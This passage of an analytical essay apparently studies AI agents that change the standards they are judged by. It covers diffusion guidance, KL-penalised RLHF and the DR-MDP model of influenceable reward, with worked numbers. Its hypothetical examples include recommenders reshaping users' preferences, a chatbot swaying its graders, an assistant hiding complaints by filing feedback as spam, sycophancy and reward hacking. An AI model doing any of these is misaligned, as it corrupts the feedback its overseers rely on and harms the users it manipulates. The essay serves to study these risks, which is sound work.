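# AI agents that can change the standards by which they are judged

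## Guided image generation and its fixed judge

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code, recommending articles, or talking with people. Developers train it by scoring what it does and adjusting it toward behavior that scores well. The judge is whatever produces the scores, which may be a person, a trained model standing in for a person, or a measurement such as a count of clicks.

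An agent that works among people can affect its judge by changing what its users want, swaying the person who evaluates it, or interfering with how the verdict is fed back into its training. This worries AI safety researchers because a high score from a judge that the agent has altered is poor evidence that the agent did well.

In one common design for image generators, a second model acts as a judge. It scores the unfinished picture and steers the generator toward a better score, and the resulting pictures look right. The judge's parameters are fixed, and no picture can change them. Some people take the success of these generators as a hopeful sign for agents. If machines can learn what a face is well enough to draw one on request, they reason, perhaps machines can also learn what people value well enough to act on it. This inference is weaker for agents that can change their judge, and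 how much weaker depends first on how the steering works.

### Making a picture out of noise

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures. The training program takes a photograph, picks a noise level at random, mixes in that much random noise, and has a neural network predict the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. After enough rounds, the network can estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise.

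To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it gradually. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program draws a slightly cleaner picture at random from a bell curve whose center is calculated from that estimate. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for most of their pictures based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and got respectable results with 25.

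Without guidance, an image model produces each picture x with a probability p(x) that roughly reflects how common such pictures are in its training data. A user who wants a picture of a corgi may therefore have to generate many images before getting one.

Guidance steers a generative model's samples toward what a separate scoring model rates highly. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy ImageNet pictures to estimate p(y|x), the probability that y is the right label for a half-finished picture x. Then they stopped training it. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same order, with the classifier trained independently and first. At each step of generation, the program computes the classifier's gradient, which is the direction of pixel change that most quickly raises the log-probability of a chosen label, such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi". The classifier contributes only this gradient.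 The program shifts the center of the bell curve slightly in that direction and draws the next picture from the shifted curve.

The size of the shift depends on a number s, the guidance scale. Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s, so the guided model aims at the distribution

p_s(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^s

where ∝ means "proportional to". A picture becomes likely if the original model could plausibly have produced it and the classifier rates it well, and s sets how much the second condition counts. Suppose two pictures are equally likely under p, and the classifier gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.45. At s = 1 the first comes up twice as often. At s = 10 it comes up about a thousand times as often.

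Dhariwal and Nichol found that they needed the larger scale to steer a generator that had never seen labels. With s = 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures around a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look as if they did. With s = 10, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the corgis looked like corgis. The standard measure of distance from real photographs (Fréchet Inception Distance, lower is better) fell from 33.0 to 12.0. The pictures also became less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real photographs the model covers, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. For a generator that already used labels, however, raising s from 1 to 10 made the distance worse, from 4.59 to 9.11.

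The formula is slightly idealized. Lu (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* that step-by-step guidance with exact gradients reaches this target only at s = 1. At other scales, it amplifies the classifier's rating of each noisy intermediate picture, which differs slightly from amplifying its rating of the finished one.

### The same formula for an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function scores each step of its behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The program's policy assigns a probability to each action it might take in any given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

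Nobody can write down a rule that scores replies properly, so developers have a machine learn one. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, set out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better. A network called the reward model then learns to give each answer a number r, in such a way that the numbers account for the choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

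exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

so a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time.

The next stage trains the policy toward answers with high r, though with a brake. Before this stage the model already has habits, picked up from a great deal of human text. Its behavioral prior, π₀, is the distribution of actions it would produce before anyone optimizes it for reward. The KL penalty charges the new policy π for leaving those habits. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averages this over the answers that the new policy gives, and multiplies by a coefficient β. Training tries to make the following as large as possible:

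(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

There is an exact solution:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Lu gives a short proof in the image-model setting. If Z is the constant that makes the right-hand side sum to one, substituting π* into the definition of KL and rearranging turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. The proof assumes that r stays the same whatever the policy does, which is no longer true once an agent can change its judge.

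Set the two results side by side:

- guided picture: p_s(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^s
- optimized agent: π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Since p(y|x)^s equals exp(s · log p(y|x)), the first line is a special case of the second, in which the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and s is 1/β. A heavier KL penalty therefore corresponds to weaker guidance.

*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) derives classifier guidance as an approximation to the reward-optimal policy. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024) goes further and treats sampling with classifier-free guidance as RLHF performed during generation, with the guidance scale setting its strength. This variant gets its steering signal from the generator itself, so it needs no separate classifier.

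Jiao and colleagues also show how sampling can produce the distribution given by the shared formula, π*. If we draw many answers from the original model and pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), the distribution of the pick converges to π* as the number of draws grows. In the ideal case, then, both procedures only reweight answers the original model could already produce, and any answer to which it gave zero probability stays at zero.

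### The argument over generated faces

The parallel matters to the debate over whether human values are "fragile". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the older worry most forcefully: a future steered by goals that miss some part of what people care about could lose nearly everything of worth. Katja Grace (2022) doubted this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. Grace observed that one could also call faces fragile, since a face without a nose stops looking like a face, yet machine-learning systems that learn to make faces do not leave off the nose. The faces Grace cited came from a website whose generator was of an older type than diffusion. It was a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures while a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones.

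Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was unimpressed. He granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but objected that the most face-like image it can produce does not look much like a human face. He asked to be told when that image looks human.

Several commenters on Grace's post thought that this missed how the technology works. A diffusion model samples from a distribution of realistic pictures rather than searching for the picture with the highest face score. Older programs did something closer to that, changing a picture to raise a classifier's score with nothing to keep it close to real photographs, and the results were grotesque. One commenter set the random input of a face generator to all zeros, the most likely point, and got an ordinary face.

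Others answered that ordinary faces were beside the point. They argued that someone who wants a superb essay wants the one that ranks highest by the writer's measure of quality, not the most likely one, and that a system that picks actions for their results will search for the highest-ranked option. One of these skeptics also noted that guidance does put pressure on the score, but that staying close to ordinary pictures limits this pressure exactly as a KL penalty would. The commenter thought this limit sacrifices quality for typicality, and that many things worth doing are not typical. The commenter also predicted that if a classifier steered a diffusion model that had never seen a face toward faces, the output would probably be nightmarish.

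Lu, like Grace's defenders, distinguishes optimization, which looks for a single point with a good value, from sampling, which has to reproduce a whole distribution and visit every region as often as it should. But in the formulas, this difference depends on s and β. As s grows, or β shrinks toward zero, p_s and π* concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs, and sampling turns into maximizing. Lu warns that going far in that direction risks near-identical outputs and reward hacking, meaning a high score without the quality that the score was supposed to measure. So Grace's defenders were right about image generators as people run them, but that tells us little about an agent whose developers have reason to raise s or lower β further. I don't think the faces show more than that, though they do count against the simplest version of the worry, that a learned concept would have obvious pieces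 missing.

Another objection in the same discussion comes closer to the trouble with agents. A skeptic imagined replacing the learned scorer with an army of perfect human labelers, and argued that optimizing for their approval would still go wrong by default, because people can be fooled by a Potemkin village, a handsome front with nothing behind it. The objection is serious, but the labelers in it keep the same standards, since they still want real houses even when they misjudge the village.

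### Fooling a judge and changing a judge

An adversarial image is one altered, often too slightly to see, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Guidance may produce such images because it changes pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's score. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that classifier guidance can be read as an attempt to confuse the classifier with an adversarial attack. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

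Some evidence suggests that ordinary classifiers still guide image generation imperfectly. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier made more robust by training on deliberately misleading pictures. The paper reports that human raters, shown pairs of images made from the same label and random starting point, had a pronounced preference for the image guided by this classifier over the one guided by the usual classifier.

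The classifier doesn't change during guided generation. It takes a picture as input and returns a score and a gradient, but its weights (the stored numbers that determine its answers) stay the same. A misleading picture can fool the classifier into giving it a wrong score, but this doesn't affect the score of any other picture. One can test whether a judge has been changed, rather than just fooled, by having it rescore old cases and comparing the results with the original scores. A frozen classifier will give the same scores, while a person who has spent a month with a persuasive assistant may give different ones.

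This difference affects how easily mistakes can be corrected. When a picture fools a classifier, other people can find the mistake, as the raters in the hardened-classifier experiment could by looking. A person whose standards an agent has changed may sincerely approve of the result, even after a second look. It may also be unclear whether anything has gone wrong, since a person's standards can change in ways few would call damage, as when someone comes to love opera through a patient friend.

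The distinction between fooling a judge and changing its standards is also less clear when the judge is a person. A classifier carries nothing over from one picture to the next, whereas a person who believes a lie today will probably still believe it tomorrow and judge other things by it. A successful lie therefore changes the person's cognitive state, which covers everything about them that affects how they would score the agent at a given moment. Even so, the agent only fooled the person if they would take back their verdict on learning all the facts, whereas their standard has changed if they would still stand by it.

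Generated pictures can also change their judges, but more slowly than an agent in conversation, which can affect its judge before the conversation ends. People who see thousands of glossy portraits may come to expect gloss. Some of them will label images for the next classifier, and some of the portraits will end up in the next generator's training data. This loop takes months or years and involves many people. The sampler also doesn't optimize for it. Each gradient points toward what the existing classifier rates highly, and the calculation doesn't account for a picture's possible effect on the next classifier.

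### Three routes to the judge

Some language models are also trained with a fixed judge. In the plain version of RLHF that Jiao and colleagues describe, the reward model is frozen, like Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, so an answer can fool the reward model but cannot change it. An agent can change its judge when the score depends on something the agent's actions can affect, and an agent working among people can affect it in three ways.

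The most familiar way an AI agent can change the standard it is judged by is to change its users' preferences. For example, a news assistant may be scored on the articles a person opens. A reader who only occasionally opened calm reports may, after a month of alarming stories, check for new ones every hour. The assistant's score then rises because the reader's preferences have changed. Formal work represents this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), a decision model in which the reward function can change and the agent can influence it.

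An agent can also sway its evaluators, who may not be the people it serves. Suppose a supervisor grades a sample of a support chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot apologizes graciously and at length. After reading a few hundred transcripts, the supervisor is grading for graciousness and has stopped checking whether customers got their refunds, even though what the customers want hasn't changed.

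The feedback channel is the physical or software path that carries the judge's verdict to the agent or its training. A scheduling assistant with access to someone's email could leave the "How did we do?" message in the inbox after a good booking and file it as spam after a botched one. This doesn't change anyone's opinion, but it keeps complaints from arriving, so training proceeds as if there had been none.

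None of these assistants needs a plan to change the judge's standards. If training strengthens whatever behavior came before a higher score, then raising the score by changing those standards can become more common in the same way as raising it by doing the job.

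## Formal models: reward functions that the agent can change

In the standard mathematical model of an agent, the Markov decision process (MDP), the agent cannot change the standard by which it is judged. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and R stays the same whatever the agent does. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

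Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that restriction. Their dynamic-reward version, the DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ that the person can be in
- a set A of actions open to the agent
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′
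- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ

The transition function determines how both the person and the world change, so the agent's actions can change θ and therefore the reward function that describes the person. Each R_θ also assigns rewards to steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a woman who is sober at noon can say how she would rate a friend for handing her the car keys at midnight, when she is drunk and asking for them.

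Carroll and colleagues use R_θ to mean, roughly, the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if someone ran it on a person in state θ. They don't assume that anyone can find the person's "true" reward function, and they doubt that there is one. The method would almost certainly produce different functions for the same person at ten and at ninety.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

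In their main example, an AI system interacts with one person, Bob. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob gives a reward of −100 to a step in which the system shows him conspiracy theories and +10 to a step in which it does nothing. The believing Bob gives these steps +100 and −100 respectively.

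The original Bob's scores are highest for a policy that never shows him conspiracies, even if he somehow becomes a believer, whereas the believing Bob's scores are highest for a policy that always shows them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

Now suppose the system's total counts each step as Bob scores it at the time. He starts with his original outlook, so the first exposure costs 100. Every later one finds a believer and earns 100. A run of H exposures therefore comes to

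−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

while doing nothing for H steps comes to 10H. At H = 2, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. At H = 3, it loses by 30 to 100, and at H = 10 by 100 to 800. Mixing the two actions doesn't help at these longer horizons, because a pause costs 100 and undoes the conversion. So from H = 3 on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, though at the start he would have hated the idea.

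At the end of the run, Bob is content and would report being satisfied if surveyed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people want.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change without any help from AI, so a change in Bob is not enough to show that the system influenced him. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Under it, the person's cognitive states follow some distribution of paths over time. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

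P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this sense, changing the person's path from what it would have been. Bob's system has no such incentive at H = 2 but has one when H is 3 or more.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly than usual, to include side effects as well as outcomes that an agent pursues. In their example, a system is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though people's reactions don't affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues earlier used a narrower definition, based on causal diagrams, in which influence counts only if control over the person's reward function would help the agent. The broader definition includes unintended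 harm, but it also includes a good algebra tutor's influence on a pupil's cognitive state, so finding an influence incentive doesn't show whether anything is wrong.

### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the matter

One can model this situation as an ordinary MDP by treating the person as part of the world, writing the state as (s, θ), and using a single reward function that takes θ as an input. Ordinary algorithms can then solve it.

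A reward function has to return one number per step, but there are two candidates for Bob's first exposure: −100, his evaluation just before he sees the material, and +100, his evaluation just after. Putting θ in the state makes both available without choosing between them. The natural default is to use θ as it stands when the step begins. This choice gives the totals worked out above and makes Bob's conversion worthwhile.

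Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any rule U that scores a whole history of states, cognitive states and actions, they construct an MDP whose state includes the history so far and whose reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U's score for the whole history. The best policies in this MDP are exactly the best policies under U. Changing rewards therefore pose no special mathematical problem once somebody has chosen U, and the difficulty is in choosing it.

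A second example suggests that the numbers alone don't determine which U is right. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she gives −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone. A nudge energizes her, and she then gives +100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. The appendix describes her problem as mathematically identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, yet a rule that uses only states, transitions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike.

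One objection is that the examples leave out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether Diana has wanted to get fit for years. If the model included these facts, the two problems would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument relies partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could draw out everything relevant and express it as rewards. Their doubt concerns practice rather than principle, and it seems right for systems that learn from clicks and thumbs-up buttons, which record very little about why a person approves.

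### When influence pays in the long run

Subtracting 10H from 100(H − 2) leaves 90H − 200, so in Bob's case influence gains 90 per step and loses 200 once. Theorem 1 of the paper extends this calculation to a class of problems.

The theorem covers a finite world without chance events, and a person with two possible reward functions, R_old and R_new. The person starts with R_old. An influence action, available in some state that the agent can reach, switches the person to R_new for good. Define the long-run average reward of a policy π as

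r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · (total reward over h steps, starting from s and θ)

where the person scores each step as they are at the time. Let s* be the state just after the influence action, and let π′ range over the policies that never take that action. If there is a policy π such that

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max_{π′} r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for some positive ε, then at any large enough horizon every optimal policy influences the person.

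In words, if the agent could get a higher average reward from the changed person than it could ever get from the person as they were, then changing them yields more total reward over a long enough time. Reaching the influence action takes a fixed number of steps and may lose some amount of reward, C. After that, the agent gains more than ε per step on average, so over H steps its net gain is at least roughly εH − C, which is positive once H is large enough. The finite world matters because any fixed policy in it eventually loops, so its long-run average reward exists and does not depend on the first few steps.

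Bob's example falls outside the theorem, strictly speaking, because doing nothing restores his original outlook. The arithmetic is the same all the same.

The theorem is hard to dismiss because it doesn't assume that the agent is clever or ill-intentioned. But it depends heavily on the condition that the changed person is easier to please, and it doesn't show how often real people meet that condition. The result is also sensitive to the exact scores. If the believing Bob gave each exposure 11 points instead of 100, a run of exposures would not beat doing nothing until H reached 112. At 10 points or fewer, it never would. Another limitation is that the theorem applies to optimal policies, which real training may not find.

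### Long and short horizons

One way to limit a system's influence on people is to keep its horizon short, but researchers had already disagreed about whether this works. Some recommended short horizons as a protection, others gave examples of one-step systems that influence people anyway, and one line of work on recommenders proposed longer horizons as the remedy. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

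A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to change someone's politics, an agent trained on episodes of five conversations can't make the change during training, so it can't learn that doing so increases its reward. A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone, as happens with Bob between the second step and the third. Both effects are reasons to prefer short horizons.

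The remaining effect is that a longer horizon can instead discourage influence, because the agent accounts for reward it would lose later. For example, clickbait gets more engagement than honest news from a trusting reader, but its misleading headline leaves the reader disillusioned, and later engagement drops. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a trusting reader gives 8 to clickbait and 5 to honest news, while a disillusioned reader gives 1 to anything. A recommender with a horizon of 1 picks clickbait. With a horizon of 3, opening with clickbait earns 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 and honest news throughout earns 15, so the recommender picks honest news.

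So a recommender that plans only one step ahead can still have an incentive to influence the user. The disillusionment sets in only after that step, and it does harm because a deployed recommender keeps making the same short-sighted choice. Even the longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. With these numbers, the best three-step plan is honest news twice and then clickbait, for 18 points, since nothing after the last step counts. The optimal policy in the paper's own version of the example does the same.

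YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They also warn that a longer horizon might lead a recommender to build addictive habits in users, which takes longer than attracting clicks with a misleading headline. They present this as a hypothetical and say nobody yet knows whether real recommenders find harmful strategies of this sort.

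Influence also need not become steadily more or less attractive as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off. Influence is optimal at horizons from 6 to 15 and at no others. In another case, which the paper describes as contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. A developer who finds no incentive for influence at two horizons can't safely assume that there is none between them.

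It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time, without planning, by predicting how much longer each video would keep the viewer watching in that session. But its predictions came from sessions in which viewers went on to see whatever the recommender offered next. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on fresh data and deploys it, each round improves the policy a little, and with accurate enough predictions it ends up at the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen. Carroll and colleagues prove this but list reasons why it may not hold in practice: long-term effects are hard to predict, audiences change, and real platforms filter and reorder what the predictor selects. Still, the fact that a system chooses one step at a time is not much reassurance that its horizon is short if it scores each step by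 predicting the rest of the session.

### Which self current training methods listen to

Bob's story has consequences for real systems only if their training resembles the objective that corrupted him. The totals depend heavily on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count at every step | Conspiracies at all H steps | Nothing at all H steps | Training method that Carroll and colleagues find most similar |
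|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 100(H − 2) | 10H | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100H | 10H | Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100H | 10H | Agents trained on a reward model learned beforehand |

A recommender of the first kind in the table adds up clicks or minutes watched, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Clicks that come from a habit the recommender created, like the news reader's taste for alarming stories, count as much as any others. However, most deployed recommenders still optimize for the next step and don't use reinforcement learning over long periods.

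When a rater judges a finished answer, the answer has already had its effect on the rater. This gives the agent even more room to influence the rater than real-time scoring does. When Bob scores at the end, he gives a single exposure 100 points and doing nothing 10, so even an agent with a horizon of 1 scores higher by converting him. Carroll and colleagues think that flattery, an air of authority and hiding information may raise ratings in ordinary RLHF for the same reason, since each can influence the rater during reading.

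Freezing the reward model doesn't prevent a policy from learning to sway its judges, because the reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had just read the answers. If confident prose swayed those raters, the reward model will score confident prose highly, and the policy will learn to produce it without ever interacting with a live judge. What the policy learns will work best on people similar to the raters, and users may differ from them.

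Scoring by the person's initial state removes the agent's reason to convert Bob, but it can reinforce unhealthy preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. This objective, one of eight that the paper compares, can even lead an agent to push a person away from their initial preferences, as in the example of an aspiring poet.

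Matching the methods to objectives requires several simplifying assumptions. The system's information must be rich enough to reveal the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, and people in the same cognitive state must react in the same way. Training must also cover the states and people that the system will encounter later. The interpretation of RLHF further assumes that each word of an answer may shift the rater's view, and that the rater returns to the same starting point before reading the next answer.

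Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose and say they did not aim for technical precision here. The label depends on what counts as a step. RLHF resembles scoring by the final state if a step is one token (a word or piece of a word), but it resembles optimization with a horizon of 1 if a step is one turn of a conversation. Carroll and colleagues argue that dropping the simplifications would probably make matters worse, because the learned reward would then mix the preferences of different people in different states, and there is no reason to expect an accidental mixture to balance them correctly. This is a good reason not to expect safety by luck, but it doesn't show that the mixture would reward influence as strongly, or in the same direction, as the simplified objectives do.

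They also point out that known faults of deployed systems, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth), are consistent with their account. A simpler account also fits. Raters may already have liked agreement, in which case a flattering answer meets their existing standards and θ hardly changes. Distinguishing the two accounts would require measuring the raters' standards before and after they read the answers.

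### Made-up numbers and a missing baseline

Carroll and colleagues present their toy examples as proofs that certain failures can happen, not as estimates of how often they do, and toy examples are good enough for that purpose. It is harder to say whether adding up the numbers in them gives a meaningful total.

A defender of real-time scoring can argue that if the believing Bob really gets +100 from each video, then over a long life his conversion is good for him, and our distaste is a prejudice. If it isn't good for him, the defender can add, the original Bob should have objected more strongly, by an amount that grows with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believing Bob could then raise his own scores to reverse the decision, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever. More basically, adding the scores together assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same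 as a point from the other, an assumption that economists and philosophers have long disputed.

Another of their examples makes the assumption look worse. A person in state A gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. Influence moves the person to state B, where they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time scoring therefore favors influence, even though the person prefers inaction in both states, because they give higher scores in state B. These scores come from reward learning, and a person can start giving higher scores without becoming happier. Someone who thinks that the person is happier in state B may still accept the result.

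Evidence can also count against an example's premises, such as the clickbait story's assumption that misleading headlines erode trust. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) reports two experiments, one with people recruited through Facebook ads aimed at those who like clickbait and the other with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each experiment randomly assigned people to read clickbait or traditional headlines, and the effect on trust was null. Trust after reading some assigned headlines is not the same as trust in a feed after a year of reading it, so the example may still be realistic, but it needs evidence beyond its plausibility.

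Another problem with the do-nothing baseline is that it can be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Bob's system can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have compared them with reverse chronological order, random recommendations, rival algorithms and no platform at all, and have not agreed on which baseline is right. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing honest news as doing nothing because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the reader's disillusionment would count as natural, and the system that served honest news would be the one exerting influence.

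### Beliefs, moods and preferences in a single θ

I think the model's largest weakness is that θ lumps together everything that affects a person's scores. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the assistant to serve breakfast, and in a DR-MDP this can count as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to describe satiation or a corrected belief as a change of reward function. They group these things together because existing reward-learning methods do, and because separating them requires contested judgments about what is a belief, a mood or a preference.

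A drawback of the model is that it doesn't always distinguish fooling a judge from changing one, because both can lead to the same R_θ. Suppose Bob now likes conspiracy videos. If he likes them because he believes that a secret society poisoned his town's water, and a chemist's report would restore his earlier preferences, then the system has fooled him. Carroll and colleagues mention a remedy for this case, which is to score each step as Bob would score it if he knew the facts. If Bob has read the report and simply enjoys the company of people who distrust chemists, no fact will restore his earlier preferences, and the remedy does nothing.

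A LessWrong post, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, argues for modeling changing beliefs separately from the reward function. The author accepts that a general reward function could already include them, but says that modeling them separately makes it possible to see when an agent would have a reason to lie. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view by studying people whose moral judgments shift over time. Some are still working out what they think, and an AI should follow the judgments they settle on. Others may have stopped weighing all the information in front of them, and there is a case for disregarding the shift. The right treatment depends on the cause of the change, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

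A DR-MDP also has no direct way to record what people think about being changed. R_θ scores what happens in the world, not changes in people's cognitive states, so it can't show that Bob would accept having his mind changed by argument but not by a feed. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limits and suggest letting reward functions score such changes explicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences adequately represent human values. If they don't, a model could track every change in Bob's preferences and still miss what he had lost.

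## Formal models: whether staying close to ordinary behavior protects the judge

Bob's recommender could take any action that raised its score. A KL penalty instead keeps a language model closer to its behavioral prior. Most behavior in that prior is harmless, since people who answer a question are rarely trying to change the asker's standards. The penalty might therefore protect the judge without anyone having to define influence, but that depends mostly on how common influence already is in the prior.

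### The optimum with a movable judge

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the penalty as a way of updating a belief on new evidence. The behavioral prior π₀ is the initial belief about what to write, exp(r/β) is the evidence about which outputs are good, and the optimized policy is the updated belief. The paper takes the reward as given. The extension to a judge that the agent can change is this report's own derivation, as are all calculations below that use invented numbers.

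Let τ be a whole trajectory: all the states of the world, the agent's actions and the judge's cognitive states θ₀, θ₁ and so on. Let P₀(τ) be its probability when the agent follows its behavioral prior. Suppose for now that the only randomness is in the agent's own choices, as when a language model writes a text alone. Training then pursues the same objective as before, with trajectories in place of single answers, and the optimum P* has the same form:

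P*(τ) ∝ P₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the proof for whole trajectories. The proof still needs a fixed reward function R, but the trajectory τ includes changes in the judge, so R can be a fixed function of τ even as the judge changes.

There are two natural choices for R. They match two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, scoring by the person's current self and scoring by their initial self:

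- R_altered(τ) adds up each step as the judge scores it at the time, using θₜ
- R_original(τ) adds up each step as the judge would have scored it at the start, using θ₀

Dividing one optimum by the other gives

P*_altered(τ) / P*_original(τ) ∝ exp((R_altered(τ) − R_original(τ))/β)

The altered judge therefore favors a trajectory by a factor that grows exponentially with the points gained from changing the judge. The penalty affects this factor only through β. It compares the agent's actions with π₀ and does not depend on θ, so it penalizes an unusual joke as much as an equally unusual lie that changes someone's mind.

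### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of trajectories under the prior influence the judge. Honest trajectories score 10 by either standard. Influencing ones score 16 by the altered judge and 4 by the original. With β = 1 and the altered judge, the odds of influence are

(0.01/0.99) · e^(16 − 10) ≈ 4.1

which is a probability of about 80%. With the original judge, the exponent is 4 − 10 = −6 instead.

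| Chance that the optimized agent influences the judge | Altered judge scores | Original judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 80% | 0.0025% |
| β = 3 | 7% | 0.14% |

At β = 1, training against the altered judge raises the average recorded score from about 10.1 to 14.8, but the average by the original standard falls from 9.9 to 5.2. A developer who saw only the recorded scores would think the training had gone well.

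Raising β to 3 prevents most of the damage, but it limits useful changes just as much. A better way of explaining algebra that started at 1% and earned the same 6 extra points would also reach only 7%.

### When the person's reaction is uncertain

People do not always react the same way to the same action. If the formula for whole trajectories is applied despite this, it raises the probability of lucky reactions as well as the actions that led to them, as if the agent could decide how people respond. Levine (2018) showed in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that this produces risk-seeking behavior, because one very good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats this optimism about people's reactions as an artifact of the method.

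Levine's correction holds the world's response probabilities fixed and reweights only the agent's choices. With the behavioral prior and β written in, the optimal policy after a history h is

π*(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β)

where Q(h, a) is the expected value of taking action a and continuing optimally, with the cost of later departures from the prior subtracted.

The uncorrected formula can give a very different result from the correct optimum. Suppose the agent tries to influence the judge in 1% of cases under the prior. Half of the attempts work and score 16, while the others annoy the person and score 0. Honest behavior still scores 10, and β is 1. The uncorrected formula gives successful influence a probability of 67%. But an attempt scores only 8 on average, so under the correct optimum the agent tries about 0.14% of the time. If failed attempts went unnoticed and scored 10,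 the average would be 13 and the agent would try about 17% of the time.

Uncertainty about how people will react therefore gives some protection, especially when people resent a failed attempt. An image generator faces no such uncertainty because its sampler makes every random draw itself, so the guidance formula for images applies exactly only to agents whose surroundings respond predictably.

### How rare an act has to be

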